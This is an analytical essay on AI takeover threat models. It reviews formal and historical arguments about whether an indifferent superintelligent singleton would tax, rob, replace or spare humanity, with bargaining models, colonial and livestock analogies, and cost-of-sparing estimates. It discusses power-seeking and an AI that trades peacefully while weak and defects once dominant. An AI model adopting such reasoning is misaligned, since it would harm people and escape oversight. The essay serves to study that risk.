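Thorstad accepts the result for indifferent agents and finds it unsurprising. He writes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He objects that the case for AI risk needs a claim about a wide variety of AIs, including those that care about people. The theorem shows that such an AI will sometimes move resources out of the human region because they do more good elsewhere. Most decision-makers do this sometimes, and often they should. The theorem does not show that the AI would take enough to disempower humanity permanently.

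That depends on the weight of the human region, which is an input to the model. Thorstad expects human designers to make it large. He also suggests simple safeguards, such as having the AI estimate the probability that people would judge an act non-catastrophic, and rule out any act for which that probability is too low.

A large weight helps people only if it is placed on something they want, as the last row of the table shows. Still, Thorstad is right that the theorem gives no reason to expect indifference. His objections give reason to think an indifferent singleton is less likely, but they don't change how people would fare under one.

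Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that the earlier theorems assume too much about the agent's goals and surroundings, and tries to do without these assumptions. In his framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Since nobody knows the goals of a future AI, he treats them as random, with no outcome favoured in advance. If one option lets the agent do everything that another would and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it.

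Real options are rarely so easy to rank by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise the chance of one outcome of its choice to one in four and leaves each of the others at one in twelve. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers A, while an agent that only wants to bring one about prefers B, which gives it a one-in-four chance instead of one in nine. We can't say which option gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney proves that no ranking of options by power can settle every such case and still predict what agents with unknown goals will do.

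The problem mostly disappears for an agent that could get near-absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost anything is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney expects most agents to be tempted to seek such power, unless their prospects are already very good or the downsides of seeking it are very large. This helps explain why an AI might try to become a singleton, but it is less useful for predicting what the AI would do once it had the power. Tarsney also leaves open when gaining power means taking it from others. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that each could get any topping by suggesting it, which gives them all absolute power at once.

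### Taxing people instead of robbing them

In the regional model, humans are part of the environment and can't refuse or threaten anything. In Henry Thompson's model, they control how much they produce. His superintelligence puts no weight on human welfare and wants to make paperclips, which requires zinc that humans own.

In the mildest version, humans can still punish theft, for example by cutting off the AI's electricity. The AI buys its zinc as long as people would lose less by punishing theft than by allowing it. In another version, several AIs are too strong to punish, but people can move their production from one AI's territory to another's. A patient AI then takes only a little, so that people stay. Under a singleton, people can neither punish theft nor move to another AI's territory.

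For this case, Thompson relies on the ruler's encompassing interest, an idea he takes from the economist Mancur Olson. Each year, the AI can trade, tax or steal. Three quantities decide between taxing and stealing (the letters are Thompson's, so S is no longer the cost of seizure):

- S is the one-time haul if the AI takes everything.
- T is the yearly tax if it leaves people enough to make further work worthwhile.
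- s is its yearly income after it has stolen everything once, when people have little reason to produce.

The AI doesn't trade with people because it earns more by taxing zinc than by buying it. So even in this optimistic model, people get nothing in return for what they hand over.

The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 for how much the AI values next year's income against this year's. A tax of T every year is worth T/(1 − δ) today. Stealing is worth S now plus s in every later year. The AI therefore taxes if

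$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \ge S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δ(S − s), and rearranging this gives

$$\delta \ge \frac{S-T}{S-s}$$

Suppose S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10. The threshold discount factor is then 70/90, or about 0.78. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values the taxes at 300 and the theft at 190, so it taxes. With a discount factor of 0.5, the taxes are worth 60 and the theft 110, so it steals.

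Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But even a long-lived AI could be impatient if it could reinvest what it took. If its industry grew by 50 per cent a year, a unit of zinc today would be worth one and a half units next year. The AI would then behave as if its discount factor were no higher than two-thirds, which is below the threshold. With these figures and constant tax receipts, stealing is the better choice at any growth rate above about 29 per cent a year. Growth that fast couldn't last forever, but the AI would be deciding whether to steal while it was still happening.

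Even a patient AI might be a harsh ruler. Thompson says the same logic covers slavery, with the AI as a rational slave-owner who provides food, healthcare and education when they raise output. He thinks it might also commit itself to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share to encourage production. But his model treats humanity as a single producer. An AI interested only in output would have no direct reason to feed people who consume more than they make, or to keep eight billion people if a smaller number would bring in more tax.

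### When machines can work the land

The threshold depends heavily on s, which Thompson takes to be what the AI can still get from the people it has robbed. He assumes that s is less than T because robbed people have little incentive to work and robbery may destroy labour and capital. Neither reason applies to an AI that clears the land of people and puts its own agents there. Thompson doesn't model this case. In the illustrative figures below, S is still 100 and T is still 30, but s also includes whatever AI agents produce on the seized land.

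| Yearly income after stealing (s) | Discount factor needed for taxing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 1.17 |

A discount factor is always less than 1, so when s is 40, no amount of patience is enough to save humans. The same is true whenever s is at least as large as T. Thompson assumes that s is smaller, which means assuming that humans are worth more to the AI than any replacement. That is the main point in dispute.

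If building the agents is expensive, the AI's patience can be bad for humans. Suppose the AI must spend 200 in the first year to clear the land and build its machines, which then yield 40 a year. It still gets the haul of 100, so its net cost that year is 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, replacing people is worth 260 and taxing them is worth 300, so people survive. At 0.95, replacement is worth 660 and taxation only 600. The AI switches to replacement at a discount factor of about 0.93. This reverses Thompson's version, in which the impatient AI is the dangerous one, because a patient AI gives more weight to the machines' future yields.

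Thompson thinks human labour would remain valuable because computing power is scarce, and the AI would rather use it for interstellar engineering than for producing zinc. But a singleton could presumably design machines that need little of its computing power to mine and refine metal.

Thompson also sets aside the cost of keeping AI agents loyal, which might have kept s lower. He contrasts his work with Gans's argument about uncontrollable offspring and says he considers the harder case, in which the AI is strong enough to control any agents it creates. Such an AI can employ as many replacements as its resources allow.

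He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish the AI nor escape from it, and the AI is impatient. By definition, humans can't punish or escape a singleton. If machines would make better use of the land than people do, the worst outcome doesn't require the AI to be impatient.

### Refusing to produce

Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that gets only one chance to take anything, in a world with many AIs, none of which has a secure claim on what people own. A singleton's claim is secure, but the case still matters because it tests how much people could gain by refusing to work. Thompson draws on the economist Peter Leeson's study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

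Humans move first, and choose to produce either a large surplus or only enough to live on. If they produce a surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only for subsistence, there is almost nothing to steal. The AI can then ignore them and use its time elsewhere, or it can pay in advance for zinc that they promise to make later. Call the value of the zinc E, the value of ignoring people I, and the discount factor over the waiting time β. The AI pays in advance if βE is at least I, that is, if

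$$\beta \ge \frac{I}{E}$$

If E is 20 and I is 15, for instance, the AI pays whenever β is 0.75 or more. Below that, it leaves people alone with the little they have. Thompson argues that people can threaten to withhold their future output, because nobody can steal zinc that does not exist yet.

The result depends on how he ranks the AI's options. In this game, robbing people who produce very little is worth less to the AI than trading with them. The tax model reverses that ranking for discouraged people. If the reversed ranking applied here too, the AI would take the little that people had rather than pay them or walk away.

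Machines create a bigger problem for the threat to strike. Refined zinc may not exist until somebody makes it, but the ore, land and sunlight already exist. Suppose the AI could seize the site and run its own mine for a profit worth 25 today. With a discount factor β of 0.9, a promise of human zinc worth 20 next period is worth only 18 today, so the AI takes the site. A strike gives it even more reason to do so, because people who produce only for themselves still occupy the land but supply nothing the AI would miss.

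Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing people own, but whose industry pollutes their world. He suggests that people could pay it to pollute less, and that the greater the harm, the stronger their incentive to find a way to pay. However strong that incentive, it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that wants nothing they have.

### Bargaining instead of fighting

People might still protect themselves by making conquest expensive. Political scientists have a standard model of this, in which two sides can divide something peacefully or fight over it. Let the total be 1. If they fight, the AI wins everything with probability $p$, and humans win everything otherwise. Fighting costs the AI $c_A$ and humans $c_H$, measured as shares of the total. The AI expects $p - c_A$ from a war, so it accepts any peaceful share at least that large. Humans expect $1 - p - c_H$.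 Both sides therefore prefer peace if the AI's share, $q$, satisfies

$$p - c_A \le q \le p + c_H$$

The bargaining range is the set of deals that both sides prefer to war, and its width equals their combined losses from fighting. If the AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning and each side would lose a tenth of the total by fighting, both prefer any deal that gives the AI between 50 and 70 per cent. The model applies even if the two sides dislike each other or want different things.

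But the deal gets worse for humans as the AI gets stronger. Their share can be at most $1 - p + c_A$. When the AI is certain to win, this equals $c_A$, the AI's losses from fighting. If those losses would be 1 per cent of the total, humans can get at most 1 per cent, and an AI that bargains well could push their share towards zero. A singleton's losses might be far below 1 per cent.

A tiny share may also be too small to live on. If people need at least 4 per cent of the total to survive and the AI would lose only 1 per cent by fighting, the AI does better by fighting than by accepting any deal that keeps everyone alive. With less than 4 per cent, most people have nothing to lose by resisting, but their resistance adds little to what the AI must give up.

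Humans and an AI may both prefer a lasting settlement to war, but humans may still attack because nobody can make the AI keep to the deal later. Suppose the resources at stake yield one unit a year for ten years. This year each side has an even chance of winning them all, and each would lose one unit by fighting, so humans expect 4 units from a war now. From next year the AI will be certain to win, and fighting will lose it only a twentieth of the nine units left, so humans could then keep at most 0.45 units. Even if the AI gave them everything this year, they would end up with at most 1.45 units, so they do better by attacking now.

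*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this model to AIs with broadly human abilities. It argues that commitment problems of this kind are especially likely between humans and AIs, because the balance of power can shift quickly. It also predicts information problems, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the systems are hard to interpret. If an AI correctly thinks it has a 99 per cent chance of winning while people put their own chances at 50 per cent, their demands can easily add up to more than there is to divide.

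Once a singleton exists, the outcome of any conflict with it is already settled. Its subjects can no longer attack early, and it doesn't need to reassure them. It could commit to limits on its own behavior, as Thompson suggests, but nobody could stop it from breaking that commitment whenever another policy served it better.

### The case for compromise

Matthew Barnett, who works at Mechanize, a start-up that builds AI training environments, is a prominent defender of the view that AIs with alien goals would compromise. In an April 2024 online discussion of Leonard Dung's paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he argued that war usually wastes more resources than a negotiated settlement, whatever the two sides value. Economists routinely model people, firms and countries as indifferent to one another, and their models don't usually predict war as the normal result.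 Barnett thinks anyone who expects AIs to be different should explain which part of these models fails.

Elsewhere, he has imagined a paperclip-maximising AI that takes a job and spends its wages on paperclips. A more capable AI would earn higher wages, so it could get what it wanted without risking a coup. On this account, being weak helps humans. Somebody as rich as Jeff Bezos has no reason to rob a minimum-wage worker, who is no threat to him and owns little worth taking. Robbing humans would also set a bad precedent, particularly for older AIs that expected newer models to overtake them.

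Much of this is persuasive for a world with many AIs. But Barnett grants that takeover might be the natural course for an agent vastly more powerful than the rest of the world combined, including other AIs, and a superintelligent singleton would be such an agent. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways, and that without this assumption the AI's choice becomes much more complicated.

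Barnett's critics also doubt that the compromise would be worthwhile for the AI. He suggests that humans could be enormously richer than today with only 0.01 per cent of the universe. One critic replied that the AI would have to decide early, when most of what it could reach was still on Earth. Eight billion people living at the population density of Bangladesh would need about 4 per cent of the Earth's land, and the AI would concede that much only if it would lose at least as much by fighting.

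The economist Garett Jones has made a simpler optimistic argument, that powerful countries today mostly trade with weak ones, so a superintelligence might do the same. *AGI & War* answers that war is wasteful today largely because people are the most valuable part of an economy. Most of the value of production goes to workers, and much less to natural resources and physical capital. If machines did the work, land and minerals would make up much more of what a conqueror gains, and killing people would reduce that gain much less. In the bargaining model, human output is part of what the AI loses by fighting, so replacing human workers shrinks the share that people could demand.

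### Legal rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, although the resulting conflict harms both. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they say that a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one some animals have, would have little effect, while economic rights would allow a long series of small trades that benefit both sides. Each side would then keep the peace because it would lose future trades by attacking. *Beyond Control*, a summary of the proposal, gives the example of an AI that trades a cancer cure for computing power to use on its own goals.

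This assumes that the AI cannot yet defeat humans without unacceptable losses. Humans could still harm such an AI, so it benefits from their promise not to attack, and human courts can protect its property. A singleton already controls its property, and humans could not harm it by attacking. An AI that expected to become a singleton could accept the rights, trade with humans while it needed their help, and then stop.

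## Historical cases of the strong meeting the weak

The formal models leave open how much people are worth to a ruler alive and working, compared with what their land and energy would yield without them. Nobody can measure this for an AI, but farmers, slave owners and colonial governments have faced much the same choice, and both optimists and pessimists cite what they did.

### Horses that couldn't earn their feed

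The number of working horses in Britain peaked in 1901, at 3.25 million according to the economic historian Gregory Clark's 2007 book *A Farewell to Alms*. They ploughed fields, hauled wagons and carriages over short distances and carried armies into battle. The internal combustion engine then took over so much of this work that fewer than two million remained by 1924.

Clark points out that there was always a wage at which all the horses could have kept working, but it was too low to pay for their feed, let alone for breeding new ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a horse eats 10 shillings' worth of oats and hay a week and does haulage worth 15. Then lorries cut the price of the same haulage to 6 shillings. Somebody would still pay 6 shillings for the horse's work, but the owner now loses 4 shillings every week he keeps it. The horses presumably always had a comparative advantage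 in something, but that work didn't earn enough to cover their feed.

Owners can cause a fall like this without a massacre if they stop breeding their animals. An AI that didn't need the land soon could treat people the same way.

Unlike horses, people can own land, save money, learn another trade and threaten to stop work, which is a reason for optimism. People whose wages no longer fed them might still live off their property, but only if the singleton let them keep it.

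But horses also had an advantage that people might lack. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares notes that the horses that remain after losing their economic use are there because some humans enjoy having them. Britain has several hundred thousand horses, most of them for riding and sport. An AI indifferent to people would, by definition, not keep them around for enjoyment.

### Ants that can't take an order

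In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023), who writes for the research group AI Impacts, develops in detail the idea that people would hire ants if the two could talk. She points out that most of what ants could offer is work, which people can't get from them by force. By force, people can only kill the ants and take their dirt and a few crumbs.

She lists 19 things ants could do for people. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, look for smoke or leaks inside a wall, carry glue to a crack, or dig a tunnel for a pipe so nobody had to dig up the garden. Farmers have used ants against crop pests since about AD 400.

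Grace also estimates what it would cost to hire ants. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food a day. That much sugar costs about $3, and she raises the wage to $5 to tempt the ants away from foraging. She bases her estimate of how much they can move on meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony needs three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, it moves about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll, so the colony could clean the floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

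The colony eats about 40 times the weight of what it clears away. People would gain from the trade only because sugar is cheap and human cleaning is expensive, with $5 buying less than nine minutes. If a cafeteria owner had ant-sized robots that ran on a few cents' worth of electricity, the owner would have no use for the colony at any wage that kept it alive.

Grace thinks people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate, and that humans and AIs wouldn't face this obstacle. Both sides would gain if people could convey even a very simple message, such as that ants who leave the kitchen will get a plate of honey in the garden and ants who stay will be killed. Grace adds that a creature that can talk is rarely completely useless, because it can at least offer to move out of the way.

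That offer saves an AI at most the effort of removing people by force, and it is worth nothing if the AI wants every place they could move to. Some readers of the essay also thought that ants lack more than language, since a cleaner has to follow new instructions and remember next week that the kitchen is still off limits. Readers worried about trust too. Suppose a worker has a one per cent chance of wrecking a machine worth a thousand times a day's output. The expected loss is ten days' output, so it makes no sense to hire that worker for a day, even for free. An AI might see human employees this way, particularly if some of them hated it.

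Grace concedes the most important difference, which is that ants can do many things humans can't, whereas humans will at some point be less useful to AI systems than talking ants would be to humans. But she argues that this needn't happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people might have niche uses for a while. Soares objects that a capable enough AI could replace people by rearranging their atoms into a better trading partner or an unpaid drone. A colony's labour looks valuable in Grace's example because nobody can yet build an ant-sized robot that does what an ant does.

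### Workers the strong kept alive

Enslaved people could talk, keep promises and learn any occupation, and their owners still took their work instead of buying it. So a common language makes trade possible but doesn't give the stronger side a reason to prefer trade to force. Yet owners usually fed the people they enslaved, because the work was worth more than the food. Medieval lords likewise got little from their fields without people to plough them, so they had reason to tie their serfs to the land instead of driving them off it.

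How well the strong treated such workers depended heavily on how easily they could replace them. On many Caribbean sugar plantations in the eighteenth century, deaths outnumbered births, and planters replaced the dead by buying captives newly shipped from Africa. Some planters reckoned that buying an adult cost less than raising a child. A planter had what Thompson calls an encompassing interest in his workers, since he owned all their future work. That interest protected the workforce as a whole, because he needed people in the fields, but it gave very little protection to any particular person.

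In the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, many landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted their tenants because sheep farmers would pay more rent. Most of the evicted families survived by moving to the coast, to Lowland cities or overseas. If a singleton wanted the whole Earth for its machines, people would have nowhere to go.

Livestock are the most numerous creatures that the strong keep for use. There are more than a billion cattle in the world, far more than there would be if people had no use for them. Soares thinks this is because humans aren't yet skilled enough to reassemble a cow's parts into something more useful than a cow. He expects the number of cows might fall sharply once laboratories can grow meat. People have also bred their animals to suit themselves, turning useful wolves into dogs, for example. A species can therefore survive while its members come to resemble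 their ancestors less and less.

These cases are evidence against the idea that the strong always exterminate the weak when they can. They don't support Hall's expectation that humans would gain from trade, because slaves and cattle would mostly have been better off if the strong had never found them. They fit Thompson's argument about a ruler much better, including the part that depends on subjects being worth more than their replacements. They offer some reassurance that humans would exist for as long as the AI needs human labour, but most people who ask the question hope for more than that.

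### Buying land and taking it

In North America, the stronger side mostly wanted land. *Raid or Trade?*, by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney (1994), studies when settlers paid for it and when they fought for it, treating each dispute as a choice between the two. Fighting is wasteful for both sides, so Anderson and McChesney wanted to explain why it became more common. In their model, as described in The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, disputes turn violent when fighting gets easier or negotiating gets harder.

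Their counts show that the United States signed far more treaties with Native Americans than it fought battles with them in each decade from 1790 to 1840, according to a summary in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaties ceased. *Raid or Trade?*, a summary from the International Center for Law & Economics, ends the mostly peaceful period at about 1830. Part of the later contrast comes from a change in the law. Congress ended treaty-making with Native nations in 1871, so the treaty count after that would have been zero even if the frontier had been peaceful.

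Anderson and McChesney give two main reasons for the change. The first is the growth of the standing army during the Mexican War of the 1840s and again during the Civil War. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, so they had a strong reason to negotiate. Afterwards the federal government did the fighting, and officers needed battles to win promotion. The second reason is that eastern tribes mostly farmed, and their neighbours recognised their rights to particular land, while Plains tribes followed the bison and had more trouble enforcing their claims, which made it harder to agree on who could sell which land.

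The point about the army applies even more strongly to a singleton, since it would have overwhelming power from the start and nobody else would have to pay for it. The point about property rights seems more favorable to humans, whose land titles today are mostly clear, but clear rights did not protect the Cherokee. They farmed productive land in Georgia, and in the 1830s a gold discovery there made it more valuable. In 1835, a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty to move west, which a simple count would presumably record like any other treaty. The Cherokee Nation called it invalid, but the army marched its people to Oklahoma anyway.

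### Why settlers usually paid

In *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, the legal scholar Eric Kades agrees with Anderson and McChesney that the United States took few acres by direct force. New England's colonists acquired most of the region's Native land in their first century and fought only two wars in that time. The United States fought three battles to clear what is now the Midwest, and lost two of them badly.

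Kades thinks Europeans paid for Native land because war was more expensive. King Philip's War destroyed or damaged more than half the towns in Plymouth Colony, and about one in twelve of its men died in the fighting. In 1763, the Great Lakes tribes captured most of the British forts in their region and killed or captured about 2,000 people. George Washington advised Congress in 1783 that it could buy Native land for less than it would spend on driving the owners out. Kades thinks Europeans would have been more brutal, or more humane, if that had been cheaper. On this account, they behaved much as an indifferent AI would.

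The US government also worked hard to keep down the price of Native land. Kades thinks that "raid or trade" is a false choice, because the government mostly used a mixture of the two. It bargained, but it also bluffed, bribed chiefs, committed fraud and threatened war. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that only the federal government could acquire land from Native nations, so sellers couldn't seek competing bids. Settlers spread disease and killed off the game that Native people hunted, which weakened the tribes before negotiations began. Scott Wood's master's thesis on the treaties, *The elasticity of force* (1992), also concludes that the government used its military strength to lower the prices it paid.

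Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, turn this into a model with four steps:

1. The settlers choose how much violence to use, which can include threats and cutting off food.
2. The Native group chooses how strongly to resist.
3. The settlers offer a payment for the land.
4. The Native group accepts, or rejects the offer and fights for the land.

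In the bargaining model, the settlers use violence at the first step, before any negotiation, because it lowers the payment the other group can hold out for at the third. They use more violence when they would lose little by it and the other group would lose a lot by resisting. A group with a closer connection to its land also faces more violence, since it would otherwise demand more to leave. If the group depends heavily on the settlers' economy, it values their money more, so they are more likely to make an offer it will accept. By the same reasoning, an AI might be able to buy land cheaply from people who already relied on the AI for food and medicine.

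Signed agreements could also fail. In 18 treaties in 1851, more than 100 Native nations in California gave up about 66.5 million acres and kept about 8.5 million. The Senate refused to ratify any of the treaties, and the nations lost their land without compensation. One senator explained that miners would enter the reservations as soon as it paid to dig there, and that the whole army couldn't keep them out.

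### How much of it was trade

People in the AI debate disagree about how to describe this history. When a critic of Seb Krier's comparative-advantage tool wrote in 2025 that Europeans hadn't traded much with Native Americans, a reader objected that the trade in furs and deerskins was intensive, that Massachusetts at times accepted Native shell beads as legal currency, and that the United States bought large tracts of its land. The critic replied that there was still far more theft than trade. Much of the disagreement is about how to classify sales made under threat. Felix Cohen, who founded the field of American Indian law, wrote in 1947 that the country had paid for almost all of its land and usually tried to deal fairly. Kades agrees that it paid but rejects most of the rest of Cohen's account.

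Comparing French and British colonization is more useful for the AI question than measuring the overall amount of trade. Both were foreign powers with guns, but Kades suggests that the French may have had more peaceful relations with Native Americans because the two powers wanted different things. The French mainly wanted furs, and Native people became their economic partners because they were much better at trapping. The British wanted farmland, which made Native people an obstacle, since farms left less room for hunting.

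Kades also cites the historian Richard White's work on the Great Lakes, where tribes and Europeans accommodated each other as long as neither could get its way by force. The accommodation ended once the Americans were strong enough to do so. Similarly, thousands of armed miners in the California gold rush had almost no official authority over them but fought surprisingly little. Their rules gave everyone claims of roughly equal value, which is about what the bargaining model predicts when everyone is armed. A singleton's subjects would be in the same position as the tribes after American power had grown.

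### The missing ability to make substitutes

In these cases, the weak kept their place when their labour was worth more than their land, when fighting them would have been difficult, or when someone was fond of them. French fur traders needed trappers, Plymouth could hardly have sustained a war, and riders like horses. These conditions match three quantities in the earlier inequality for replacement: the gains from trade (G), the cost of seizure (S) and any value placed on the weak for their own sake (H). The good fit deserves some suspicion, because it is easy to find one of the three in any story once the ending is known. Still, the horses and the Highland tenants are fairly good tests, because their abilities hadn't changed when their owners and landlords found a better use for the money or the land and got rid of them.

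None of the conquerors in these cases could manufacture substitutes for people at will. Planters had to buy enslaved people, and the supply depended on wars and kidnapping in Africa. The United States largely replaced the people whose land it took, and Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo quote the historian Patrick Wolfe's phrase "Settler colonialism destroys to replace". But the replacements had to be born or cross an ocean. The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, doubling about every 25 years, and each new settler took years to raise and wanted his own land. An AI with enough hardware could copy a trained AI worker in minutes, and the copy might not want land or anything else.

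Horses are a closer match for humans facing replacement by AI agents than any conquered people, because theirs is the only case here in which the substitute was made in a factory. Engines replaced only the horses' muscles, though, and each tractor still needed a human driver. The machines also couldn't build or repair themselves, yet with them British owners got rid of more than a third of their working horses in 23 years.

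Unlike settlers and Highland landlords, a superintelligence could leave the weak in place and still have the rest of the solar system to use, which favours humans. The settlers and landlords wanted particular land because they had few alternatives as good.

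## How much it would cost the AI to leave humans alone

The abundance objection is that space holds so much energy and matter that an AI wouldn't bother to take the Earth. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber supplied the premise in a talk reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017). He said AIs would realise that most resources are in space, not in the biosphere, since less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth. Bardi draws the comforting conclusion in *The Limits to AIs*, and thinks humans and AIs compete for land only for now. Once AIs find better energy in space, they may leave most of the Earth to people, with a boundary between the two like the treeline between forest and grass.

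Machines can run both in orbit and on the ground, so an AI with enough machines for both has no reason to give up a site on Earth just because there is a better one in space. An AI that starts on Earth can also reach Earth's resources first, and has to launch something to get at the rest.

Space is so large that an AI might lose very little by leaving the Earth alone, even though the Earth could still be worth something to it. People on both sides have tried to estimate how much the AI would lose.

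### The price as a fraction

A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion need about 800 billion watts. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. Keeping everyone's body going would therefore take about 2 parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output, if none of it were wasted.

Leaving people all the sunlight they get now would take much more. The Earth blocks a disc of light with its own radius $R$, while at the Earth's distance $d$ the Sun's light has spread over a whole sphere. The Earth's share is therefore

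$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{(6.4\times10^{6})^2}{4\times(1.5\times10^{11})^2} \approx 4.5\times10^{-10}$$

This agrees with the figure in Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight. He got the figure from an AI model and checked it only to the nearest power of ten.

An AI that plans to spread beyond the solar system could use far more energy than the Sun provides. *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), by the philosopher Toby Ord, calculates the limits of what any civilisation could reach. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, even something that left the Earth today at the speed of light could only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. That sphere contains about 20 billion galaxies, whose stars give off roughly 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. The Sun contributes about one part in 10²⁰ of that, so an AI could leave the whole solar system untouched forever and give up almost none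 of the energy within its reach.

The AI would lose far more by delaying its expansion into space. The radius of the reachable sphere is about 16.5 billion light years and shrinks by about one light year every year. Because volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, the fraction lost each year is about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion and estimates the loss at about three galaxies a year. He had already used the figure in his book *The Precipice* (2020) to argue that humanity has no need to rush into space.

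Sparing people could delay an AI because its first factories would be on Earth. If it builds as fast as it can, the heat and pollution will make the planet unlivable, so to keep people alive it must either build more slowly or move its industry into space sooner. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He put the total gain from killing humans at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources.

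Ryan Greenblatt gives more detailed estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He distinguishes three things an AI might preserve: the Earth's environment, human bodies (perhaps in shelters while the oceans boil), or only "uploads" (computer emulations of scanned brains).

| What the AI gives up or preserves | Calculation or estimate | Share lost |
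|---|---|---|
| Food energy for 8 billion people | 8 × 10¹¹ W ÷ 4 × 10²⁶ W | 2 in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output |
| Power that humanity uses now | 1.2 × 10¹³ W ÷ 4 × 10²⁶ W | 3 in 10¹⁴ of the Sun's output |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | R² ÷ 4d² | 4.5 in 10¹⁰ of the Sun's output |
| The whole Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ W ÷ 4 × 10⁴⁶ W | 1 in 10²⁰ of reachable starlight |
| One month of delay | 1 ÷ (12 × 5 billion) | 1.7 in 10¹¹ of the reachable universe |
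| One year of delay | 1 ÷ 5 billion | 2 in 10¹⁰ of the reachable universe |
| Everything gained by killing humans | Christiano's guess | 1 in 10¹² to 1 in 10⁹ of the AI's resources |
| Human bodies | Greenblatt's estimate: probably under a month's delay, very likely under a year's | well under 1 in 10⁹ of the AI's resources |
| The Earth's environment | Greenblatt's estimate | probably under 1 in 10⁹ |
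| Uploads only | Greenblatt's estimate | about 1 in 10¹², perhaps less |

Greenblatt's figure for human bodies is consistent with Ord's. A month of delay would lose the AI about a sixtieth of a billionth of the reachable universe, and it could wait five years before it lost a full billionth. It would lose a trillionth in less than two days, so the estimate for uploads implies that scanning eight billion brains would delay the expansion by less than two days in all, and it's hard to see how anyone could know that.

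Ord's figure assumes that the standard model of cosmology is right that the universe's expansion is speeding up. The figure doesn't depend much on how fast the AI's spacecraft are, since he finds that the proportion lost is nearly the same at any speed from 2 per cent of the speed of light upwards.

The guess of a month is much less certain than the cosmology, but rapid growth makes a short delay plausible. If the AI's industry doubles every month and it leaves people 4 per cent of the Earth's land, the share one of Matthew Barnett's critics thought too much for an AI to concede, it starts with 96 per cent of the land it could have had and catches up in about two days. If people kept nine-tenths of the land, it would need 3.3 doublings to catch up, or a little over three months. Even with a doubling time of a year, the resulting delay of 3.3 years would lose it less than a billionth of the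 reachable universe. This calculation leaves out the heat from the AI's industry, which would force it off the planet at some point if people were to keep living outdoors, and nobody has worked out how long the move would take.

The delay might also overlap with a wait the AI wanted anyway. Ord estimates that waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by one part in 5 billion. A singleton has no rivals, so it could easily spend a year testing its spacecraft, and building a little more slowly on Earth during that year might not postpone the launch.

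### Why a small price can still go unpaid

Yudkowsky agrees that sparing humans would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources, but he argues that this doesn't mean the AI would do it. Suppose the AI builds a Dyson shell, a swarm of collectors that surrounds a star and catches all its light. Leaving a gap so that Earth got its usual sunlight would reduce the energy the AI collects by about 4.5 parts in 10¹⁰. Bernard Arnault had $170 billion when Yudkowsky was writing, and the same fraction of that is about $77, which Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger but doesn't.

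Even if he gave his money away at random, a particular stranger would almost certainly get nothing. He would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more things than that he could spend $77 on.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay thought Arnault was a bad example because he does give money away. One put his gifts at around $100 million, more than a million times what the stranger wants, and said people would have been right to expect so rich a man to spare something for the less fortunate. Another thought the comparison was unfair to humans, who would only be asking to keep what they already had. In his version, you found a company that makes $77 a year, Arnault seizes it and grows it until it makes $170 billion a year, and you ask him for a pension of $77 a year so that you don't starve. The reader expected the real Arnault to agree.

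The essayist Gwern answered that Arnault's charity goes to causes he chooses, such as the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, and that an AI would have no reason to choose humans. He imagined GPT-100, a distant successor of today's systems, explaining that if it gave humans an Earth, all the GPT-99s would want one too. Someone replied that humans' claim differs from the GPT-99s' because humans built the first AI.

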